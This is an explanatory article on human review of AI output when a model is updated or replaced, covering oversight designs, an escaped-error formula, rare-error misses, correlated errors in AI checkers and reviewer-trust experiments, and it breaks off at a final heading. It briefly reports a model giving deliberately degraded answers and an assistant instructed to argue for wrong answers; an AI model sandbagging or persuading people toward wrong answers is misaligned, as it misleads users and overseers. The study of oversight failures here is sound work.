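# Human review of AI output when the model is updated or replaced

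## What is human review of AI output, and what can change beneath it?

Human review of AI output, also called having a "human in the loop", is a step in a workflow where a person must approve, correct or reject what an AI system has produced before it takes effect. Insurers use it for claims and police forces use it for face searches, and the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems require human oversight. Organisations usually design the review, and sometimes test it, around one model. Models change often, though, and the review can keep the same staff and the same buttons when a different model produces the output.

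A small insurance claim shows how human review can work. Since July 2025 the insurer Allianz has run a system in Australia called Project Nemo, which prepares claims of up to AUD 500 for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* gives the example of Laura, a customer in Adelaide who claims AUD 250 after 20 hours without electricity. Seven AI agents, programs that each handle one part of the job, process her claim. A planner starts the process and a cyber agent monitors data security. Other agents check that her policy covers spoiled food, that a storm hit her area and that there are no signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the sum. An audit agent then writes a summary for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. The whole process takes under five minutes, and Allianz says that payout decisions are "never automated".

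This claim illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. Allianz is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work; a provider is a company that supplies the model. The reviewed process consists of the model, the rules that decide what people see, and the reviewers. Suppose the payout agent misreads a receipt and proposes AUD 450. If the claims handler notices, she has caught an error. If she clicks "approve", it is an escaped error, and the money goes out. The catch rate is the share of the model's errors that reviewers detect and correct. An insurer can estimate it by adding known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the queue.

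After a few months, the handler will have a mental model of the system: she will have learned from experience where it is right and where it fails. She might trust it on weather but double-check it on handwritten receipts. She may also have developed automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking.

When the provider releases a new model, its backward compatibility is the degree to which it is still right on the cases the old one got right. A release that reads handwriting better but has begun to confuse dates is not fully backward compatible. The insurer may be able to delay the change by using a pinned version, which is a fixed and dated release, instead of a general model name that the provider may point to a different model. Once the insurer switches, it can test the whole reviewed process again, which is called re-validation.

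### Three forms of human oversight

Nemo's handler decides on every payout. Other arrangements require less of people, and a quick way to tell them apart is to check what happens to a case if nobody acts on it.

When a person must approve each output, nothing happens until they do, so Laura's claim waits in the queue. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this reviewer to a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without them. This is the strongest form of control and the slowest, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), reviewers start rubber-stamping when the volume gets too high.

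When people review only a share of cases, a rule selects which ones. Often the rule is a triage threshold, a score cut-off that determines which cases a person reviews, or how closely. Allianz handles pet insurance claims in Germany this way. Software reads the invoices customers upload, compares them with the policy data and sends a claim to staff when the result is uncertain. Allianz reports in *For People. For Pets. For Trust* that 49.7% of those claims went through fully automatically in 2025.

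Monitoring AI from a distance is usually called "human on the loop" oversight. Every output takes effect by default, but a person can step in. Baum and Laux call this person a switch, meaning that she can redirect the process but it runs without her. If she reads the logs once a week instead of watching live, her corrections affect only future cases. Allianz's dashboards, which compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes, are a tool for this kind of oversight.

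A model change affects each arrangement differently. A handler who approves everything is at least shown the new errors, though she may not notice them. With a triage threshold, nobody reviews an error that has a high confidence score. Someone monitoring a dashboard learns of the error from the totals, after the payments have gone out.

### Why people confuse them

A claims queue that pays out after ten minutes unless a handler objects could look almost identical on screen to one that waits for her click, but it no longer needs her approval to pay. Baum and Laux find the same break in an influential scale of automation levels. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. On the scale this is one more step along a continuum, but Baum and Laux argue that it is a change in kind.

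Habit can also blur the line between human-reviewed and automated decisions, even when the process hasn't been redesigned and someone still presses the approval button. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

Allianz uses the phrase "human-in-the-loop" in three ways. For Nemo, it means that a professional makes each payout decision. In the company's principles for responsible AI, it means that designated people monitor a system and can intervene. In the announcement of a partnership with the AI company Anthropic, it refers to staff who take over sensitive or very complex cases. None of these uses is dishonest, but a customer who read only the phrase could not tell whether a person would look at her claim.

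Allianz is not unusual. Ballerini (2026), writing for the clinical-trials industry in *Human-In-The-Loop In AI Validation And Control*, observes that many systems whose owners claim a human in the loop actually have a human on the loop. Some of the confusion comes from the term's history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recounts that the term combines several traditions: in aviation the human prevents harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises the consequential act, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback that developers use for training.

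*Humanwashing* (2026) points out that when regulation exempts systems in which a human plays some role, organisations have a reason to claim a "human in the loop" and do no more. European law also contains two different ideas of what the human is for. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and on its wording the mere presence of a person might be enough to avoid it. Article 14 of the AI Act is about effective oversight. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared monitor under Article 14 may protect people better than someone who perfunctorily approves each decision under Article 22.

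Which risk a human can reduce depends on when they act. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, advance approval may prevent a harmful action, monitoring may detect one, and later remediation may contain the damage. An organisation that calls all three "human review" leaves unclear which of them it has.

### Validity belongs to the whole process

Review is valid when the reviewed process, with the model now in use, keeps harmful errors below the level the organisation accepted. Suppose an insurer accepts five wrong payouts in a thousand, and a test in spring finds three. That result applies only to the model, routing rules, handlers and pace of work at the time of the test. If the provider updates the model in summer, the review may well still be valid, but the spring test can't show that because it measured a different process.

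*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability, *R*, as the probability that a randomly drawn case comes out right when a given agent performs a given workflow under a given oversight policy, meaning the rules for when a human steps in. The paper treats reliability as a property of the human-AI configuration, not of the reviewers alone. A different agent therefore means a different *R*, which has to be estimated again.

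The human part of that quantity isn't constant either. Chatrath and colleagues warn that reviewers' success rate may shift when the routing rule changes, because a stricter rule may send them systematically harder cases. If nobody has measured how well reviewers do, a system gets only a conditional pass under their method, which holds only if the reviewers are as good as the organisation assumed. Many deployers are probably relying on such a conditional pass without having written down the condition.

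What reviewers can see matters as much as how good they are. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe et al., 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as one control inside the workflow, which an organisation has to validate like the rest. It notes that a reviewer at the end of a chain can reject an implausible result but still be unable to detect an earlier fault that the interface doesn't expose. It therefore counts oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. Nemo's handler, for example, gets a summary by the audit agent. If the weather agent looked up the wrong town and the summary said only "storm confirmed", even the most careful handler would have no way to catch the mistake.

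Time is the easiest of these to lose. The Mondaq article contrasts a reviewer who has time to disagree with one who must clear several hundred items by the end of the day, though both may have the same permissions. A new model that writes longer summaries could move a reviewer from the first situation to the second without any change in staffing.

### What can change while the screen looks the same

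When British police run a face search on the Police National Database, the software lists the custody photographs most similar to an image of a suspect. A specially trained operator then decides whether any of them match, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition*. The operator's task can stay the same through several kinds of change to the rest of the system.

- The model may get a new version. The police search received an updated algorithm in 2021, as Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.
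- A different model may take its place. The current search uses an algorithm from the company Cognitec, according to the Home Office, which has chosen one from another supplier, IDEMIA, for a new national face-matching service.
- Somebody may revise the prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every request, or the source documents it consults. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the prompt of its coding tool Claude Code to make answers shorter, and removed it four days later after one evaluation showed a 3% drop, as the company explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. An insurer that loads a new edition of its policy wording makes the same kind of change.
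- A score cut-off may move. Wilding and Boffey describe how police chiefs raised the confidence threshold for face matches after a review in September 2024 found bias in the system; the share of searches that returned potential matches fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained, and the old threshold was back the next month.
- The provider may alter the safeguards, which are the training, filters and access rules that stop a model from answering certain requests. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable, some users in the life sciences and cybersecurity met refusals or deliberately degraded answers, and the company made those safeguards visible only two days later, after a public outcry, as McClune (2026) recalls in *AI's human in the loop means you*.
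- Some requests may go to another model. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model whichever model the user had selected. Fallback, the automatic re-running of a blocked request on a different and usually less capable model, is a special case of this.

These kinds of change overlap in practice, and a change can be larger or smaller than its name suggests. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different names, but the company describes them as the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. The threshold episode needed no new software, but it left operators with mostly empty results. Essex Police (2026) explain that, for live face-recognition cameras, a higher threshold means fewer false matches but also fewer of the wanted people found.

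Every change on the list alters the system between a claim and its handler. The claims can also change while the system stays the same. After a big storm, Allianz receives a surge of food-spoilage claims, which may differ from ordinary claims in ways that affect the model, such as having more photographs taken in the dark or more missing receipts. The EDPS describes a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla in autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. The software had not been replaced, but its training data underrepresented those conditions.

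Source documents can seem to be either part of the system or inputs to it. The policy wording that a coverage agent consults is part of the system, because the insurer chooses it and it affects every claim, while Laura's receipt is an input.

A model change happens on a specific date, even if the deployer learns of it late, and a deployer with advance notice can test the new version before it reaches customers. Changes in the inputs are often gradual and unannounced, so the deployer has to monitor incoming cases. Both can happen at once, as when the error rate rises after an update in the middle of storm season. One way to separate them is to run a stored set of old claims through the current system several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same claim on the same day. If the system now makes errors on claims it used to get right, it has changed. If its results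 are the same as before, the new claims are the more likely cause.

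## What does a review step assume about the model?

When an organisation decides that its review is good enough, it accepts that some number of errors will get past the reviewers. A short formula gives that number:

escaped errors = N × Σ (error rate × (1 − catch rate))

*N* is the number of cases in some period, such as a month. Σ means adding up the results of the calculation in brackets for each type of error. The error rate is the share of all cases in which the model makes an error of that type. The catch rate is the share of those errors that reviewers detect and correct, so 1 − catch rate is the share that gets through. If a score cut-off lets some cases skip review, the catch rate for those cases is zero. The formula leaves out cases where a reviewer "corrects" an output that was right, so an organisation has to count those separately.

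In an invented example, an insurer's model handles 1,000 claims a month and makes 100 errors. Eighty are obvious, such as a payout ten times the size of the receipt, and 20 are subtle, such as a receipt from the wrong week. Handlers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones. Then the provider releases a new model that makes only 60 errors, but 50 of them are subtle. Handlers still catch the same share of each type.

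| Error type | Catch rate | Old model's errors | Escaped | New model's errors | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 90% | 80 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Subtle | 30% | 20 | 14 | 50 | 35 |
| Total | | 100 | 22 | 60 | 36 |

The model's errors fell by 40%, but the number that got past the handlers rose by 64%. The handlers' overall catch rate dropped from 78% to 40% only because most of the easy-to-catch errors were gone. A manager who saw just that figure might send the handlers on a refresher course, although nothing about their work had changed. If at least 27 of the new model's 60 errors are subtle, more errors get past the handlers than with the old model.

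Some errors cost more than others, and harm weights can account for this by multiplying the number of escaped errors of each type by the average harm per error. Suppose an obvious error that escapes costs the insurer AUD 400 and a subtle one AUD 50. The old model's escaped errors then cost AUD 3,900 a month and the new model's AUD 2,150, so the upgrade is an improvement after all. Whether the new model is better depends on which errors the insurer cares about, and that is easier to settle before the upgrade.

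The figure of 22 escaped errors holds only while these stay the same: how often the model errs, what kinds of error it makes, which cues reveal the errors, how much output each reviewer gets and what the model refuses to do. If a second AI model helps the reviewer, the figure also depends on that model failing on different cases from the one it checks.

### What kinds of error the model makes, and what gives them away

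In the example, the assumption about kinds of error fails, and this matters because reviewers catch some kinds much more often than others. Real gaps between catch rates vary. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI program that checks published papers for mistakes, using 90 planted ones. The program found 60% of them, ranging from 54% of those in cross-references to 67% of those in formulas. With a gap that small, a change in the mix of errors would have little effect on the overall catch rate.

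People reviewing AI drafts can be about equally poor at catching omissions and errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors. If a new model left out more facts but misstated fewer, the share of mistakes they caught would change little. But they missed at least two thirds of both kinds, so most of any increase in the total would reach patients.

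Reviewers can't check everything equally closely, so they also rely on cues such as a clumsy sentence, an empty field or a total that doesn't add up. If a new model writes more smoothly, the cue can disappear while the error remains. In the formula, an obvious error has then become a subtle one, even though the model errs as often as before. A Business Today column by a partner at the consultancy KPMG in India similarly argues that AI errors are often well written and lack the hesitation that might signal a junior colleague's mistake. That is a practitioner's opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits how people check each other's work.

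A new model that is not fully backward compatible makes new errors in some cases where reviewers had learned to trust the old one.

### How much output each reviewer gets

A catch rate of 90% applies only at a certain pace of review, and it falls when reviewers no longer have time to disagree. A cheaper or faster model can cause this by itself, because it gives the organisation a reason to send more work through it. *N* then rises as the catch rate falls, and the two effects multiply in the formula.

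A more accurate model doesn't necessarily free up staff time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output in fields where errors cause large losses, distinguishes judging an output from responding to it once someone has accepted it. Higher accuracy can reduce only the work of judging. The work of responding grows with the number of accepted outputs, however accurate they are. An insurer that cuts its claims team in proportion to the drop in the model's error rate may therefore leave each handler with less time per claim.

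Plans for AI-assisted review often assume a single rate at which reviewers catch errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags payment errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Few organisations that buy such a system will have tested a lower rate, such as 60%. At that rate in the simulation, 17 jurisdictions reach the target if people review only the flagged cases, and 24 do if ordinary review continues alongside. Ordinary review can also find errors that the AI never flagged, so the combined arrangement depends less on how well the AI detects them.

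### What the model refuses to do

A model that declines a request, or reports that it can't read a receipt, passes the case to a person. These refusals reduce errors, even if nobody planned it that way. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a result that a system that answers consistently across different wordings of a question can avoid errors only if it can abstain.

Suppose the old claims model returned no figure for 30 illegible receipts a month, and the handlers worked those out by hand. The new model always returns a figure. If it misreads ten of those receipts, the handlers receive ten more wrong figures, with no sign that the receipts were hard to read. The insurer may even count the change as a success, because the model now completes more claims.

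The provider can also cause trouble by tightening the safeguards. If the model then starts refusing to process claims that mention medicines, the handlers have to do those claims from scratch, which leaves less time to check the rest. If a fallback model takes those claims instead, some of the errors in the queue come from a model that the insurer may never have tested with its handlers.

### How often the model errs

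The formula treats the error rate and the catch rate as independent, but they are connected. People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. As a model improves, its errors become rarer, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

The best-known demonstration that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare is *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered, overlapping pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

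One explanation for missing rare targets is that people who keep answering "no" start to answer too fast. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, with 20 young adults who each did 1,400 trials. When tools appeared in 50%, 10% and 2% of the pictures, participants who couldn't correct their answers missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools. Participants who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed 4%, 10% and 10%, a much smaller rise that was not statistically significant. Many of them had evidently seen the tool and pressed the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the effect probably didn't explain misses in slower work such as radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

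A hospital experiment six years later suggests that it does. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one sitting, where half had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the test session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the test session. The test session differed from the clinic in more than prevalence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence. But if motivation had made the difference, one would expect the radiologists to do better in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

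Rarity also matters separately for each type of target. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A claims handler who sees date errors every day and currency errors twice a year may likewise be more likely to miss the currency errors, even if the model's total error rate stays the same.

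The newest synthesis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's ability to tell a target from a non-target hardly changed, but they wanted more evidence before saying that a target was there, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because a long run of "correct, nothing there" teaches them to expect nothing. In some classification tasks without this feedback, people instead began to count doubtful cases as targets.

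Reviewers of AI output seldom learn right away whether they were correct, so laboratory figures may overstate the drop in their catch rate. Caruso and colleagues also found that smaller studies reported larger effects, which may indicate publication bias. Researchers still disagree about the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute their 60 participants' misses mainly to wandering attention.

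On these numbers, fewer errors escape review in total when errors are rarer. In 1,000 of the 2005 pictures, people would miss 35 of 500 common tools but only three of ten rare ones. If they caught rare tools as reliably as common ones, they would miss 0.7 on average instead of three. An organisation that applies the old catch rate to an improved model will therefore underestimate the number of errors that escape, by a factor of about four in this case.

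In the insurer's example the effect could work in both directions. Obvious errors fell from 80 in 1,000 to ten, so handlers might start to miss a larger share of them. Subtle errors rose from 20 to 50, so handlers might get better at catching those. If handlers now catch 70% of the obvious errors, three escape. To bring the total number of escaped errors back to 22, they would have to catch 62% of the subtle ones, about twice the share they caught before. Practice alone seems unlikely to achieve that.

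Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports that most of the remedies his laboratory tried did not work. The one that seemed to help was a short period of practice with many targets and full feedback before a stretch of work with few targets. Some evidence suggests it also helps airport screeners.

Adding a second or third reviewer can also fail. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgements reduced most kinds of error, but in one experiment, where 10% of the cases were targets, more judgements led to more misses. This can happen when the pool decides by majority. If three people judge independently and each misses a target 60% of the time, the majority misses it 65% of the time. If one objection is enough to stop a case, they miss it 22% of the time, but they also stop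 more cases that were fine.

*Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

Nearly all of the experiments on rarity used pictures. The effect could be weaker or stronger for a handler who compares a written summary with a policy, because checking facts is a different task from spotting a shape. The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues read text, but the study reports only the share of errors they caught, not how that share would change if the drafts got better.

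### Whether an AI checker fails on different cases

Some organisations use a second AI model to flag outputs that look wrong before they reach the reviewer. This checker is useful only if it is right where the first model is wrong. Suppose a checker misses, at random, 10% of the old claims model's 100 errors. Ten errors then reach the handler without a flag. If the checker shares the misunderstanding behind half of the errors, it misses those 50 as well as 10% of the rest, so 55 arrive without a flag. The handler may check those 55 less carefully than if there were no checker.

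Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how alike two models' mistakes are, called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. It matters because two good models mostly agree by both being right. If each gets 90% of four-option questions right, they will agree on about 81% by chance. If they actually agree on 87%, their CAPA is about 0.3. A score of zero means they are no more alike than independent models. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

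Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models mark, without an answer key, other models' written answers to 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for the marked models' actual accuracy, the correlation was weaker but remained for all nine judges. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. These results are correlations, they rely on exam-style questions to measure similarity, and the models are now several generations old.

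Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two of 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

Asking more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on legal questions and took the majority answer, which was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote can't distinguish a shared mistake from a correct consensus.

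In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), however, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements, and their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on average for research tasks and 20.6% for coding. Some of the difference from Kim and colleagues' result probably comes from the task, since an exam question often has one tempting wrong option that attracts many models. Some of it comes from the measure. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and two models can often give the same wrong answer to those while rarely being wrong on the same question. For an organisation with a checker, how often the model and the checker fail on the same case matters more.

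A small experiment by Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, comes closer to what such an organisation would do. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight outside model did no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work. The records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output, so they are hard to verify.

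A model can catch some of its own errors simply because checking is a different task from writing. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in 89 pieces of code that they had written and that a mathematical tool had proved insecure. The models recognised 79% as insecure, but the test included no secure code, so a model that called everything insecure would have scored 100%.

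Other blind spots are common to AI checkers, whichever company made them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI judges of clinical notes were much worse at noticing what a note left out than what it got wrong. None of the five kinds of remedy it tested, including extra votes and rewritten prompts, made the detection of omissions usable. If a new model errs mostly by leaving things out, an AI checker that worked well with the old model will miss most of those errors.

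Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models' answers overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too, and underrates more accurate ones, because it marks their right answers wrong wherever it is mistaken. An insurer that installs a better claims model but keeps the old checker should therefore expect more false flags, and claims handlers may stop reading the flags if they keep finding them to be false. If the insurer also replaces the checker with the same provider's newest model, the false flags may go away, but the two models are then likely to share more errors.

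## Do reviewers notice when the AI becomes less reliable?

The formula for escaped errors takes the catch rate as given, but the rate would rise if reviewers noticed that a new model erred more often, trusted it less and checked its work more carefully. Experiments published in 2026 offer only limited evidence that reviewers do this. People adjusted best when they learned straight away whether the AI had been right, and in some experiments many failed to adjust even then.

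### Forty-eight participants and a failing AI

The closest test of a failing model is an experiment in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). The 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors) each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. They had read beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. The researchers edited the recommendations so that nine were right in the first block of ten sounds, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction. They describe no step in which participants learned the true diagnoses.

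The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. From the second block on, they did better than the AI, because they overrode some of its errors, but worse than people judging the sounds unaided. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% accuracy there means the participants caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing at random.

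Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Average trust, on a scale from one to five, fell from 3.40 to 3.03 while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound on their own before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. This is called cognitive forcing, and its advocates hope that people who have already formed a view will treat the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence. The technique made no difference overall, and in the last block this group was right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The accuracy of their unaided answers did not decline over the four blocks, but participants often abandoned a correct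 first answer. Their confidence in their first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the system.

The 13-point gap in the last block is fairly weak evidence on its own. The pattern across all four blocks was statistically significant, but with 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the last gap is only about 1.75 standard errors. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would still occur about one time in twelve. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that a first judgement helps, but much less reason to think that it does harm.

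The study has other limits, which don't all bias its results in the same direction. Participants worked in a laboratory on one isolated task, with no patient to examine and almost no history to read. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero within 40 cases, which few updates would cause, and a slide from 95% to 90% would presumably be harder to notice. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the drop in participants' performance, although the steady accuracy of their unaided answers is evidence against this. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so their effect on that block's result can't be separated from the effect of the wrong recommendations.

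### Why disagreement is a weak alarm

Even an attentive reviewer who never learns the truth has little to go on. The main clue she has is how often she and the AI disagree. For a yes-or-no judgement, if the two make their mistakes independently, that share is:

disagreements = h × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a

Suppose a physician is right about 75% of heart sounds unaided. She will disagree with the AI on 30% of sounds if it is 90% accurate and on 45% if it is 60% accurate. In a block of ten sounds, disagreements would rise from three to four or five, which is easy to miss.

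When the AI gets worse, the share of disagreements in which it is wrong changes much more than the number of disagreements. With the good AI, the physician is wrong in three out of four disagreements, so deferring is sensible. With the degraded AI, the AI is wrong in two out of three, so deferring usually leads her to the wrong answer, and nothing on the screen shows her that this has changed. In the extreme case, an AI that is always wrong contradicts every right answer and confirms every wrong one, so it can only lead a physician who answers first and then reconsiders to abandon right answers.

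Reviewers are more likely to defer to an AI after a period of good performance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the clinical evidence, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 45.5%. The AI was fake and its error rate was far higher than that of products in clinical use, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this would happen at work.

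Reviewers adjust somewhat with continued exposure to a less reliable AI. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), researchers lowered the quality of an AI that helped people choose moves. The share of good moves among people's final choices fell from 70% to 21% in the first five trials after the change, then rose to 33% in the next five. The answers people gave before seeing the advice barely changed, so, as with the heart sounds, the damage came when they saw the AI's output. Of the 48 participants whose baseline was high enough for the comparison, four got back to at least 90% of it.

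Hospital clinicians have also routinely used an unreliable model without recognising the problem, since each of them saw its alerts one patient at a time. Sánchez recounts that the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that warns of sepsis, ran in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers did, across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The model was poor when outsiders first checked it, rather than made worse by an update, but a reviewer would have the same difficulty noticing either problem.

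### What changes when people learn the answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied whether people found out the truth. Students answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how far the students still followed it.

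In the third experiment, with 420 students, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence. Among students who had seen the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant persuaded 67% if it had been right on all four earlier questions and 21% if it had been wrong on all four. Among students who got no feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48% respectively, a difference that chance could explain.

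Feedback helped less when the students were unsure of themselves. In the first experiment, students had little confidence on the fifth question, and 61% still followed the assistant that had been wrong four times, although they had seen the right answer each time. In the second experiment, without feedback, 89% followed it, about the same as the 90% who followed the assistant that had always been right.

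Jones and colleagues found that people's reliance on the AI was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed errors. They had expected people to start out sceptical and grow more trusting. A reviewer who has just received a new model is therefore likely to start by accepting its output, however reliable the model is.

Knowing the subject gave students some protection. In the first conversation, about a question on which the student felt confident, the assistant persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. In the third experiment, a message that only named the answer persuaded 17% of students, while a conversation persuaded 42%. If a new model argues its case at greater length than the old one did, reviewers may become easier to sway even if its accuracy has not changed. However, the participants in the first three experiments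 were psychology undergraduates, and the assistant was instructed to persuade them, which an ordinary claims model is not.

The best evidence that people can recalibrate comes from *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026). Its 200 participants watched an animation of coloured dots, saw which colour an AI judged the most numerous and how confident it was, and guessed whether it was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. They got feedback after every guess. Over 50 trials, their accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with an AI whose confidence was a straightforward guide to its accuracy, from 55% to 87% with an overconfident one, and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. The median participant finished the whole experiment in about nine minutes.

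Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The AI's stated confidence is *c*, the person's estimate of how likely the AI is to be right is *v*, her baseline trust is *b*, and the weight she gives to stated confidence is *w*. After each case she compares *v* with the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and shifts *b* and *w* in proportion to the gap. Reviewers who never learn the outcome have no gap to correct, which would explain why the students without feedback went on trusting the assistant.

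In a fourth version, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never learned this pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions. Those who failed kept treating the feedback as largely irrelevant to what confidence meant. The AI behaved the same way throughout each session, so the experiment mostly shows people learning a new system. Only the reversed version required them to drop an assumption they had brought with them. A reviewer whose model changes has to learn the new system and drop old assumptions, usually with slower feedback.

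### When feedback does not help

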